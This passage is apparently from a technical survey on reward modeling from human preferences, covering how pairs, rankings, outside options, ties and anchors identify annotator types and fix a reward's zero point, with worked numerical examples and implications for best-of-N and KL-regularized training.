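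Top choices don't determine pairwise preferences either. Suppose annotators choose from A, B and C, and half choose A and half choose C. The ones who choose C might all prefer A to B or all prefer B to A, so the share of all annotators who prefer A to B could be anything from 50% to 100%. Full rankings of the three responses would determine both the top choices and the pairwise preferences, as long as people's preferences don't change with the list.

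The same problem occurs with longer lists. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. For any three of the responses, both populations give the same rankings in the same proportions. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

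### Opposite preferences cancel in pairs

A developer who wants to serve different types of annotators has to learn what each type wants, usually without knowing which annotators belong to which type. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study when this is possible. They assume that a response has known features, such as length or relevance, and that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with a weight vector β that varies between annotators. They want to recover the distribution of β in the population when each annotator makes only one choice.

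Pairwise comparisons can't always identify annotators' preferences. Suppose half the annotators have preferences β and the other half have the opposite preferences, −β. If the first half choose A over B with probability σ(z), the second half choose A with probability σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The average is 50% for every pair and every β, so it doesn't reveal β.

The same problem arises with uneven splits. One annotator with preferences β and one with −β have the same combined effect on pairwise data as two indifferent annotators, so pairs show only how many more annotators hold a preference than hold its opposite. Suppose 70% of annotators like long responses and 30% like short ones just as strongly. Those who like short responses cancel an equal number who like long ones, so the pairs look the same as if 40% liked long responses and 60% didn't care about length.

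Rankings of three responses can distinguish these populations. In the next table, annotators who like long responses give weights of 1, 10 and 100 to the short, medium and long responses, and those who like short ones give weights of 100, 10 and 1.

| | 70% like long, 30% like short | 40% like long, 60% don't care |
|---|---|---|
| Long preferred to medium | 66% | 66% |
| Medium preferred to short | 66% | 66% |
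| Long preferred to short | 70% | 70% |
| Long chosen from all three | 63% | 56% |
| Medium chosen from all three | 9% | 24% |
| Short chosen from all three | 28% | 20% |

People who prefer shorter or longer responses rarely choose the medium one, but people who don't care about length choose it a third of the time.

### When one choice from three is enough

For the positive result, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from economics by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*. If each annotator follows the multinomial logit with a reward of this form, a single top choice from each annotator identifies the whole distribution of β under four conditions:

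- Each list has at least three responses.
- The features of the responses can take any value in some region around zero.
- The features of the responses that annotators see don't depend on their preferences.
- Extreme preferences are rare enough for the averages of β, β², β³ and so on to determine the distribution. Normal distributions, among others, meet this condition.

The need for a third response comes from the shape of the choice formula. Suppose one response in a list of K has a reward that exceeds the others' by a small amount z, and the others are equal. The probability of choosing it is

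e^z/(e^z + K − 1) ≈ 1/K + (K − 1)/K² · z + (K − 1)(K − 2)/(2K³) · z²

Averaged over annotators, the z term gives their average preference and the z² term shows how widely their preferences vary. When K is 2, the z² term and all higher even-power terms are zero, so variation that is equal in both directions has no effect. When K is 3, the z² term is z²/27.

That coefficient is small, so a model that is identifiable can still be hard to estimate. If the weights in the length example were 1, 2 and 4, the medium response would get 29% of the choices in the first population and 31% in the second, and telling the two populations apart would take a few thousand lists. The conditions are also hard to meet for language models. A developer rarely knows in advance which features matter, and when people write their own prompts, the responses they see depend on their interests.

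The alternative is to collect many pairs from each annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's β can be calculated from that person's choice probabilities on enough varied pairs. This requires at least as many pairs as features, so a representation with 4,000 features would require at least 4,000 pairs from each annotator.

### Searching for types with EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed an algorithm, EM-DPO, that looks for types while training a language model for each one. It starts with K copies of a language model and alternates between two steps:

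1. For each annotator, estimate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's estimated share of the population multiplied by the probability that its copy gives to that annotator's choices.
2. Retrain each copy on everyone's choices, with each annotator counting in proportion to the probability from the first step.

A second algorithm combines the copies into a single language model. It is designed to minimize the largest regret, meaning the reward that the worst-served type loses by not having its own model.

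To compare pairs with lists of three, the researchers simulated annotators who each had one of three personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. 30% of the annotators had each of these, and the other 40% had the third. Each annotator chose once which of several phrases described them best. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that the trained models predicted correctly.

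| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO with pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO with lists of three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The pattern fits the theory. With pairs, the opposite personalities largely cancel out, and the models learn mainly about the third. Lists of three help the models learn about the opposites, but provide only part of what a developer would gain from knowing the types. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of identifiability, because a choice from three can carry more information than a choice from two even when both identify the types.

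In a second test, the researchers used opinion polls to simulate annotators from four countries, with 32 questions per person. EM-DPO with pairs predicted choices about as accurately as a single model, but the algorithm for combining the copies reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73.

### How many types can a ranking reveal?

The result about opposite preferences allows any distribution of preferences. Pairs can reveal more if the developer knows that there are exactly two types. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) showed in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* that when the types are equally common, choices from lists of two and three identify both, but pairs alone are not always enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) then proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that with five or more responses, the win rates for all the pairs identify two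 Bradley-Terry types and their shares of the population, with rare exceptions. These exceptions, which include exact opposites, have zero probability of occurring when preferences are drawn at random.

Five responses are needed because four give fewer pairs than unknowns. With four responses, each of the two types has three independent reward differences, which together with the types' relative size makes seven unknowns, but there are only six pairs. With five responses, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

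This result is hard to apply in practice because it requires accurate win rates for all ten pairs of responses to one prompt, which typical preference data don't provide. Preferences close to an exceptional case would also take a very large sample to identify. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for choices from lists but leaves open the case of more than two types.

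Full rankings contain more information than pairs, but Zhao and colleagues proved that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses can't always identify k Plackett-Luce types. Rankings of three responses are therefore not always enough to identify two types. We can construct an example using the method in their proof. Suppose annotators rank A, B and C, and everyone is indifferent between B and C.

- In the first population, 20% of annotators put A first with probability 0.2, and the other 80% do so with probability 0.6.
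- In the second, 70% put A first with probability 0.4, and the other 30% do so with probability 0.8.

Each of the six possible rankings has the same probability in both populations, with A first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%. Yet a fifth of the people in the first population like A less than B or C, while nobody in the second does.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Fox and colleagues, which combines choices from many lists and assumes that the same feature weights explain all of them. The example has a single list, and each type can give its responses any rewards. The theorem's conclusion that three responses are sufficient therefore depends on the assumed link between lists as much as on the third response.

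With four or more responses, full rankings always identify two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that the two types can also be identified when annotators rank only their top three, or when some name their top two while others compare pairs.

Zhao and colleagues prove that identification fails only in exceptional cases for up to two types with lists of six or seven items, and for up to six types with lists of eight or nine. They point out that an earlier analysis of an Irish election found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates, a case that neither of their positive results covers. A different set of blocs might have explained the same ballots equally well.

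Li and colleagues try to overcome the limit by lengthening the rankings. Their algorithm, MoPLEx, generates extra responses and places them below the ones that annotators ranked. They tested it on rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, treating each criterion as a type. MoPLEx matched 71% of rankings to the right criterion, while EM-DPO with pairs matched 27%, barely better than guessing. However, no annotator judged the extra responses, so any gain in identifiability comes from assuming that they are worse. The extra responses also account for only part of the improvement: MoPLEx predicted 75% of pairwise preferences correctly with them and 71% without them, compared with 59% for EM-DPO.

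### Average reward cannot be read from anonymous pairs

A developer might not need to know the types if they could learn each response's average reward across them. But anonymous comparisons can't always show even the order of those averages. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous choice formula of the Bradley-Terry kind.

For example, two populations can both choose A over B about 60% of the time but differ in which response has the higher average reward. In the first, everyone has the same preferences, so A's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. In the second, two-thirds of annotators prefer A with odds of 9 to 1, and one-third prefer B with odds of 999 to 1, so A's average reward is lower by about 0.84. Making the minority's preference even stronger would hardly change how often they choose B, but it would change the average a great deal.

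The theorem describes the worst case. If there are exactly two types and at least five responses, the result of Zhang and colleagues implies that pairs usually determine the average. But this depends on the assumed number of types and on the exact shape of the logistic function, which converts how rare a choice is into a strength of preference.

Some information about who made each choice would make the task easier. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each annotator are enough to estimate how much preferences vary, which allows a better approximation of average reward. If a developer can get a label from every type on each pair, there is an exact method, which keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. Let d₁, …, d_m be the differences in reward between A and B for the m types. Then

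P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(d₁) × … × e^(d_m) = e^(d₁ + … + d_m)

The log odds among unanimous pairs are therefore m times the average difference. In a test with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text, reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for models trained on anonymous labels. However, the method throws away every disagreement and requires the types to be known in advance.

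### What a forced answer hides

Some annotators have no preference between two responses, or think the two can't be compared. If they have to pick one, their answers look like everyone else's. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) separate three things that forced answers combine: the overall lean toward one response, the lasting disagreement between annotators, and the share of people who would rather not choose. They assume that this last group picks either response with equal probability.

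Anonymous forced choices identify only the share of choices each response receives. A 50/50 split could come from annotators whose preferences all waver, from two equal camps with fixed preferences, or from annotators who have no preference and choose at random. If 70% choose A, the share who would rather not choose could be anything from zero to 60%. At the upper limit, 40% of annotators want A, nobody wants B, and the other 60% choose at random, with half of them picking A.

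Asking the same annotators the same question twice identifies lasting disagreement between them. Suppose 70% of annotators always choose A and 30% always choose B. Two different annotators disagree 42% of the time, but no annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. If instead every annotator chooses A with probability 0.7 each time, both rates are 42%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates is half the variance between annotators in how they lean, which is their measure of lasting disagreement.

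Repeating a question doesn't show how many people would rather not choose, because someone who always flips a coin gives the same pattern of answers as someone who wavers between two real preferences. Letting annotators decline to answer does show this, but it can't separate wavering from a lasting split. A developer therefore needs both kinds of data to identify all three quantities, though a small sample of each can supplement a large set of ordinary pairs. Repeated questions work only if annotators judge the pair afresh each time instead of remembering their earlier answers. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated answers.

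## How an outside option gives the reward a zero point

A comparison shows only which response is better, so two excellent responses can produce the same comparisons as two useless ones. An outside option, an extra answer that lets the annotator reject every response in the choice set, helps to tell these cases apart. It fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt, so a positive reward means annotators would accept the response more often than reject it. The zero point depends on how strict the annotators are and on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and near-duplicate responses can shift it a lot.

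### Rejection as one more choice

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build the model by adding one item to the choice set. Let u(i) be the reward of response i on the usual scale, which has an arbitrary constant, and let C be the reward of rejecting everything. C acts as a threshold that a response has to beat. The annotator adds independent Gumbel noise to every u(i) and to C, then takes the option with the highest total. The derivation of the multinomial logit works exactly as before, so with J responses

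P(response i) = e^(u(i)) / (e^C + e^(u(1)) + … + e^(u(J)))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^C, and writing r(i) for u(i) − C, gives

P(response i) = e^(r(i)) / (1 + e^(r(1)) + … + e^(r(J)))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(1)) + … + e^(r(J)))

The outside option now has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1. The two probabilities have the same denominator, so their ratio is e^(r(i)), and

r(i) = log( P(response i) / P(reject all) )

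A response's reward is therefore the log odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. Adding 10 to every r(i) would now change the predicted share of rejections, so the data determine the additive constant.

The next table shows two prompts for which annotators prefer A to B equally strongly but differ in how often they reject both.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen | 30% | 72% |
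| B chosen | 10% | 24% |
| Both rejected | 60% | 4% |
| Odds of A over B | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Difference in reward, A minus B | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Reward of A | −0.69 | 2.89 |
| Reward of B | −1.79 | 1.79 |
| Predicted acceptance of A shown alone | 33% | 95% |
| Predicted acceptance of B shown alone | 14% | 86% |

A Bradley-Terry fit to the choices between A and B can't distinguish the prompts, because the odds are 3 to 1 for both. With the outside option, both responses to the first prompt score below zero, and both to the second score well above it. The last two rows apply the formula to a list with one response, where the probability of acceptance is σ(r). A reward of 0 means annotators would accept the response half the time if it were the only one they saw.

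Developers can fit this model by maximum likelihood, like any other multinomial logit. The loss for one list is log(1 + Σ e^(r(j))) minus the reward of the chosen response. If the annotator rejected every response, the subtracted reward is 0. Lists may have any length, including one.

Adding an outside option to a pair of responses makes a choice set of three, so IIA now matters, and the formula can be wrong in the same ways as for any longer list.

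### What the zero measures

Rho and Lee let the threshold C vary with the prompt. They expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one, where small errors matter less. They never estimate C separately, because the model learns only u − C. A reward of 1 for a poem and 0.5 for a proof therefore means that the poem exceeds the standard for poems by more, in units of noise, than the proof exceeds the standard for proofs, not that the poem is better. Comparing rewards between prompts still has some basis in people's choices, which it lacked when the data contained only pairs.

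The wording of the instruction also moves the threshold, so a reward of 0 has meaning only relative to that wording. "Reject both if neither is safe to show a customer" will produce more rejections than "reject both if neither makes any sense". If the stricter wording raises C by 1 for every annotator, it lowers every reward by 1 and doesn't change the differences between rewards.

Thresholds also vary between annotators. Suppose half of them would accept a response 95% of the time, and the other half, who are stricter, would accept it 20% of the time. When it is the only response, they accept it 57.5% of the time overall, which gives it a reward of about 0.30. Because that reward is above zero, the response counts as acceptable, even though half the annotators usually reject it.

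Even the same people can become stricter over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that hides the models' names until people have voted. A voter can pick either answer, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed, leaving 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%.

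Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in 2023 and at least 50 from February 2024 onward. The share of votes rejecting both answers rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. If we count every other vote as accepting at least one answer, the log odds of acceptance fell from 1.70 to 1.19. In the outside-option model, this equals subtracting about 0.5 from every answer's reward over roughly five months.

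The order of the models hardly changed. Among votes for one answer or the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few models, so the stability is clearest for 2024.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu attribute most of the change to the voters. The rise was 1.90 points a month within the same voter and 2.30 within the same voter judging the same pair. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the estimate. However, the log contains no prompt text, and it identifies voters by network address, so it may sometimes merge several people into one. The votes also don't show whether voters raised their threshold or read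 more closely, which would have the same effect by lowering the perceived quality of the answers.

Pooling rejections from 2023 and 2024 is a practical danger for a reward model because the two years have different zero points. Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that a fixed reference helps. They estimated each month's shift from pairs that did not involve a given model. Subtracting that shift reduced the average upward trend on the model's own pairs from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could make the same correction by including a fixed set of old responses in every batch of new ones.

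### Why rejections should keep their natural share

When one label is much more common than the others, machine learning engineers often balance the data before training. If the model includes an outside option, this balancing shifts the reward's zero point.

The first prompt in the table has shares of 30% for A, 10% for B and 60% for rejection. If the developer discards two-thirds of the rejections at random, 100 judgments are reduced to 30 for A, 10 for B and 20 rejections. A's reward rises from −0.69 to log(30/20), or +0.41, and B's rises from −1.79 to −0.69. Both increase by log 3, about 1.10. A's reward is now above zero, so A looks acceptable even though annotators would reject it two times out of three.

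Rho and Lee take the general formula from work by Manski and Lerman in 1977. If Q is the true share of an outcome and H is its share after rebalancing, the fit converges to

r′(i) = r(i) + log( H(i)/Q(i) ) − log( H(0)/Q(0) )

where outcome 0 is rejection. In the example, the responses' shares grow by a factor of 5/3 and the share of rejections shrinks by a factor of 5/9, and the logarithm of the ratio of these factors is again log 3.

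In the simplest case of rebalancing, the developer keeps a fraction k of the rejections, chosen at random and at the same rate for every prompt. Each reward then rises by −log k and the differences between rewards don't change, so Rho and Lee's warning that rebalancing corrupts the scale of the rewards as well as their level is too pessimistic for this case. A developer who has recorded k can recover the original zero by adding log k to every reward after training.

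Balancing each prompt separately does more damage. If the developer adjusts the data for both prompts in the table until rejections make up a third of each, the shares for both become 50%, 16.7% and 33.3%. This makes the two prompts identical in the data and removes the only evidence that the first had poor responses.

The original share of rejections can help a developer decide what to do next. Rho and Lee suggest improving the language model that produces the responses if annotators reject most lists, and they suggest that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit may be enough if annotators reject almost none. The zero point is also less precise when rejections are rare. With 100 judgments per prompt, the standard error of A's reward is about 0.22 for the first prompt, which has 60 rejections, and 0.51 for the second, which has four.

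### The same response in a longer list

In the outside-option model, every extra response in the list lowers the predicted probability of rejection. If J responses each have reward 0, the model predicts that annotators reject the list with probability 1/(J + 1), which is 50% for one response, 33% for two and 10% for nine. This is reasonable if the responses differ enough for each to have its own chance of pleasing the annotator, but nine versions of the same answer are little more likely to please the annotator than one.

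Suppose the responses are near-duplicates and annotators reject the list half the time, however long it is. The other half of the choices are split evenly, so each response gets a share of 1/(2J). Its estimated reward is

log( (1/(2J)) / (1/2) ) = −log J

The response would get a reward of 0 if it were shown alone. In a list of four copies, the extra copies lower its reward to −1.39, and the fitted model predicts that only 20% of annotators would accept it on its own, when half of them would.

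The cause and a possible remedy are the same as for the reversal with two near-duplicates, where the copies split their supporters. Suppose annotators rank all the responses and also draw a line below the last acceptable one. The line then has a place in the ranking, and we can fit the model with the line as a response whose reward is fixed at 0. Half the annotators put every near-duplicate above the line, and the other half put every one below it. The table shows each near-duplicate's reward.

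| Responses in the list | Top-choice fit | All-pairs fit, with a line | Full-ranking fit, with a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −1.39 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 9 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.90 |

The all-pairs fit is correct at every length, because each near-duplicate ranks above the line in half the rankings. The full-ranking fit rates the near-duplicates too high, for the same reason that it overrated A and A′ in the earlier example.

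Rho and Lee acknowledge that they assume IIA, which they call a tolerable approximation when all the responses answer one prompt. They add that correlated responses would need a richer model. But near-duplicates occur among responses to the same prompt, especially when a single language model writes all of them. Their best-of-N experiment can't test how well the approximation holds, because its reward model was trained on choices from simulated annotators. They simulated these choices by adding independent Gumbel noise to scores from a sentiment classifier, so IIA held by construction.

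If a developer mixes lists of different lengths, the fitted zero is a compromise between the zeros for those lengths. Keeping the length constant avoids this, but the zero still depends on that length and on the amount of repetition in the lists. Asking about each response separately avoids the problem altogether but requires more questions.

### How people behave when they can decline

Under IIA, an outside option takes the same proportion of choices from every response. If 50% of annotators would choose a medium-length response, 25% a short one and 25% a long one, and the outside option attracts 20% of annotators, the shares should fall to 40%, 20% and 20%. Consumer researchers have tested this kind of prediction by comparing shoppers who must choose a product with shoppers who may also choose nothing.

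The best-known experiments, by Dhar and Simonson in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), found that a no-choice option weakens the compromise effect. *The Impact of Consumers' Choice Deferral Behavior on Their Intertemporal Choice Preference* describes the result as applying to people without a definite preference. Dhar and Simonson attribute it to unsure people taking the safe middle option when forced to choose, but declining when they can. In the example, the 20% who decline might then all come from the medium response, reducing its share from 50% to 30% and leaving the other two at 25% each. The odds of choosing medium over short would fall from 2 to 1.2.

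Some annotators who choose a bland response in a forced comparison may not like any of the responses. With an outside option, these annotators can reject every response instead, so data collected with and without that option can yield different reward differences, and possibly a different order, from the same people.

People may reject all the options even when the options are good. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) found across seven studies that people were more likely to put off a choice when no option was clearly more attractive than the others. The logit, by contrast, predicts fewer rejections whenever an option improves. If A has a weight of 3 and B's weight rises from 1 to 3, the predicted share of rejections falls from 1/5 to 1/7. If annotators instead decline more often because the choice has become harder, the fit will lower the rewards of both responses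 even though B has improved.

Tversky and Shafir had made a similar argument in *Choice under Conflict* (1992), where they reported that enlarging or improving a set of options can make people more likely to defer choosing. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* has since cast doubt on whether these effects replicate, based on 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that difficult comparisons will produce many rejections, but can easily check whether close pairs are rejected more often.

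In *The Decision-Conflict Logit*, Gerasimou (2020) lets the outside option's weight depend on the list instead of fixing it at 1. A large weight can represent a hard decision. The odds between any two responses still don't depend on the rest of the list, so the reward differences stay the same, but the zero point changes from list to list. The near-duplicates above fit this pattern, with the outside option's weight growing in proportion to the number of copies.

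Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that merely having the option to reject everything changes how people decide. If they are right, the option could affect how annotators choose between responses even when nobody uses it, so a developer who wants to pool such data with forced choices should first check that the odds between responses agree in the two datasets.

All these experiments concern purchases or similar decisions, where "nothing" often means "I'll keep looking". *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* points out that consumer studies have often merged refusing the options with postponing the decision, and it offers participants both answers. Annotation has the same ambiguity, since one annotator may press "neither" because both responses are wrong, and another because they can't decide between two good ones. Only the first annotator's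 answer is evidence about where the zero point lies, so the form needs a separate button for "can't decide".

### "Neither" and "both bad" in existing data

Some preference datasets already contain an outside option. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared two responses to each prompt. They could choose one of six ratings for which response was better and by how much, or "Neither response is valid", which was for pairs so bad that picking the better one was pointless. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences.

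The researchers then excluded the "neither" labels from the training data. Fewer than 10% of the samples had under three usable judgments, either because of this exclusion or because annotators skipped the task, so the "neither" labels can't have been very common. Rho and Lee object that the exclusion treats a measurement of quality as noise.

If the multinomial logit holds, excluding rejections removes the zero point but leaves the reward differences unchanged, because the odds of A over B among annotators who choose a response are still w(A) to w(B). But when annotators differ in strictness as well as taste, excluding rejections can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose 50 lenient annotators never reject anything and choose A over B by 30 to 20. Of another 50 strict annotators, 40 reject both responses and the other ten choose B over A by 7 to 3. With the rejections excluded, A wins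 by 33 to 27. If all the strict annotators had to choose and split in the same proportion as those ten, B would win by 55 to 45.

Including the rejections in a multinomial logit fit doesn't restore B's lead, because the fit reproduces the observed shares of 33%, 27% and 40%. The data don't show what the 40 strict annotators would have picked if forced to choose. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest recording this by having every annotator make a forced choice and then answer a separate question about acceptability. The forced choices give the reward differences for all annotators, and the acceptability answers set the zero point.

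Chatbot arenas have collected far more rejections than HelpSteer2-Preference, but their rankings mostly don't use the information that both responses were bad. Of the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ordinary ties. Their Bradley-Terry ratings count both kinds of vote as half a win for each side, so a tie between two terrible answers counts the same as a tie between two excellent ones. *RSI Arena* (2026) does the same, using ratings fitted the way the successor to Chatbot Arena fits its leaderboard.

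Half-wins also shrink the differences between answers, most of all where the answers are worst. For the first two prompts in the earlier table, annotators who made a choice preferred A to B by the same odds, 3 to 1. Splitting the first prompt's 60% of rejections equally gives A a score of 60% and B a score of 40%, so the odds fall to 1.5. Splitting the second prompt's 4% gives 74% and 26%, so the odds fall only to about 2.8.

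### Anchors: judging each response against a fixed standard

Another way to get a zero point is to ask people for an absolute label, such as "good" or "bad", for one response at a time. They then compare each response with a standard instead of with the other responses, so the length of the list doesn't matter.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two standards at once, because their model has an additional unknown. They give each response a mean reward m and a standard deviation s, to represent how much people disagree about it. People's rewards for the response follow a normal distribution, and the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

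Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As with Bradley-Terry rewards and their noise, pairs determine neither the level of m nor the common scale of m and s.

Now fix two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the response's reward exceeds each of them. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, the model gives two equations, m − τ₁ = s·z₁ and m − τ₂ = s·z₂. Their solution is

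s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 for "passable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of people find a response at least passable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is about 1, z₂ is 0, and the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2. If 98% find another response at least passable and only 2% find it good, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. One threshold would fix only the zero, as in the outside-option model, where the noise sets the scale. The second threshold adds a unit of measurement, the distance between "passable" and "good".

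The proof requires the share of people who put a response above each threshold. Most preference datasets have no such judgments, so Fang and colleagues scored responses with an existing reward model or with ratings from a judge, usually a language model, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The resulting labels are much weaker than what the proof requires. "Good" means good compared with the rest of the dataset, and one fixed score per response doesn't directly measure how much people disagree.

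Scores from a reward model trained on pairs raise a further difficulty. The pairs don't determine how scores compare across prompts, so anchors based on those scores can carry arbitrary differences between prompts into the new model. Fang and colleagues report better results than competing methods on four datasets, which suggests that the labels carry useful information about quality but doesn't show that they place the zero where people would.

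HelpSteer2-Preference has human anchors, because its annotators rated each response on a five-point scale before comparing the two. Ratings are coarser than comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which is a reason to collect both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got their best results by training models to predict the ratings first and then training them on the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. One such model scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, compared with 93.0% for ratings alone and 92.7% for the best model trained on comparisons alone.

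However, RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so a model could get every answer right even if its zero point were meaningless. The second stage of training can shift the zero learned in the first, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on it. A developer who wants to keep that zero would have to train on the ratings and the comparisons at the same time, as Fang and colleagues do with their anchors.

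### Why ties set no zero

A tie button looks similar to a "both bad" button, and arenas that count each as half a win treat them as the same. They measure different things. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two classical extensions of Bradley-Terry that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference between two items is too small to notice. In the Davidson model of 1970, the probability of a tie is

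2ν·√(w(A)·w(B)) / (w(A) + w(B) + 2ν·√(w(A)·w(B)))

where ν controls how common ties are. If we multiply both weights by 100, the factor cancels and the probability stays the same. The Rao-Kupper formula has the same property. With ν = 1, two equal responses tie half the time whether both are brilliant or both are nonsense. Ties show that two rewards are close together, but they give no information about the level of either.

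Ties can still improve the estimated reward differences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on translation and summarization. Adding closely matched pairs to ordinary Direct Preference Optimization, with one response labeled the winner, made the trained models worse. Labeling the same pairs as ties and using the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula avoided that loss of quality. *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization; Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also reports better results than the ordinary method after training on datasets with up to 30% ties. In both methods, a tie pulls the two rewards toward each other, but the training objective doesn't depend on the level at which they become equal.

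A model can use both buttons if it keeps them apart. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, do this for Chatbot Arena votes. They train a language model to read a prompt and predict how well each of 130 other models would answer it. To account for "both bad" votes, they imagine a fictitious bad model whose reward is always 0. With weights w(A) and w(B), their formulas are

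P(A wins) = w(A) / (w(A) + λ·w(B) + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + w(A) + w(B))

B's probability has the same form as A's, and the remaining probability goes to ordinary ties. The parameter λ is at least 1, and ties become more common as it grows. When λ is 1, ordinary ties have probability zero and the formulas become the multinomial logit with an outside option.

If λ is 2 and the weights are 3 and 1, A wins 50% of the votes, B wins 12.5%, 17.5% are ties and 20% are "both bad". Multiplying both weights by ten cuts the "both bad" votes to 2.4% and raises the ties to about 25%. The data reflect the higher quality because voters have one button for two good answers they can't choose between and another for two bad ones.

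## What the differences mean for a reward model in use

A developer might use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, to train a language model, or to decide whether a response is good enough to show. These uses depend on different properties of the reward, so an error that ruins one use can be harmless in another.

| Use | What it needs from the reward | Does a constant added to every score for one prompt matter? |
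|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The order of responses to the same prompt, especially at the top | No |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the original model | The reward differences between responses to the same prompt | No |
| Comparing responses to different prompts, for example to filter a dataset | Reward differences across prompts | Yes |
| Accepting a response, rejecting it or declining to answer | The zero point | Yes |

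### Where the constant cancels

In best-of-N, adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the same response on top, as does any other change that preserves the order. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average quality of the selected response depends on the scores only through their ranks within each prompt. If an all-pairs fit and a full-ranking fit put the responses in the same order, best-of-N picks the same response with either.

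For best-of-N, a reward model only has to put the responses in the right order, so developers could replace Bradley-Terry with any method that does so. Sun and colleagues make this argument about reward models in general, but training usually depends on the size of the differences between scores too.

A common training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original language model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model produces response y, the best possible trained model produces it with probability

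π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y′)·e^(r(y′)/β)

This is the optimum because the objective for any model π equals β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*), and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. Adding a constant c to every reward for the prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by e^(c/β), so the probabilities stay the same. The constant can still make training noisier, which is one reason developers subtract an average reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, samples several responses to a prompt and scores each relative to the group's average, so the constant cancels at every step.

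The size of the differences between rewards affects how often the trained model produces each response. Suppose the original model produces A, B and C equally often, their weights are 4, 2 and 1, and β is 1. The trained model then produces them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time. Doubling every reward keeps the order but changes the shares to 76%, 19% and 5%. The developer could undo this by doubling β, but no choice of β can correct a fit that exaggerates some differences more than others.

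### Thresholds and comparisons across prompts

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct. For uses such as blocking unsafe responses, it recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities.

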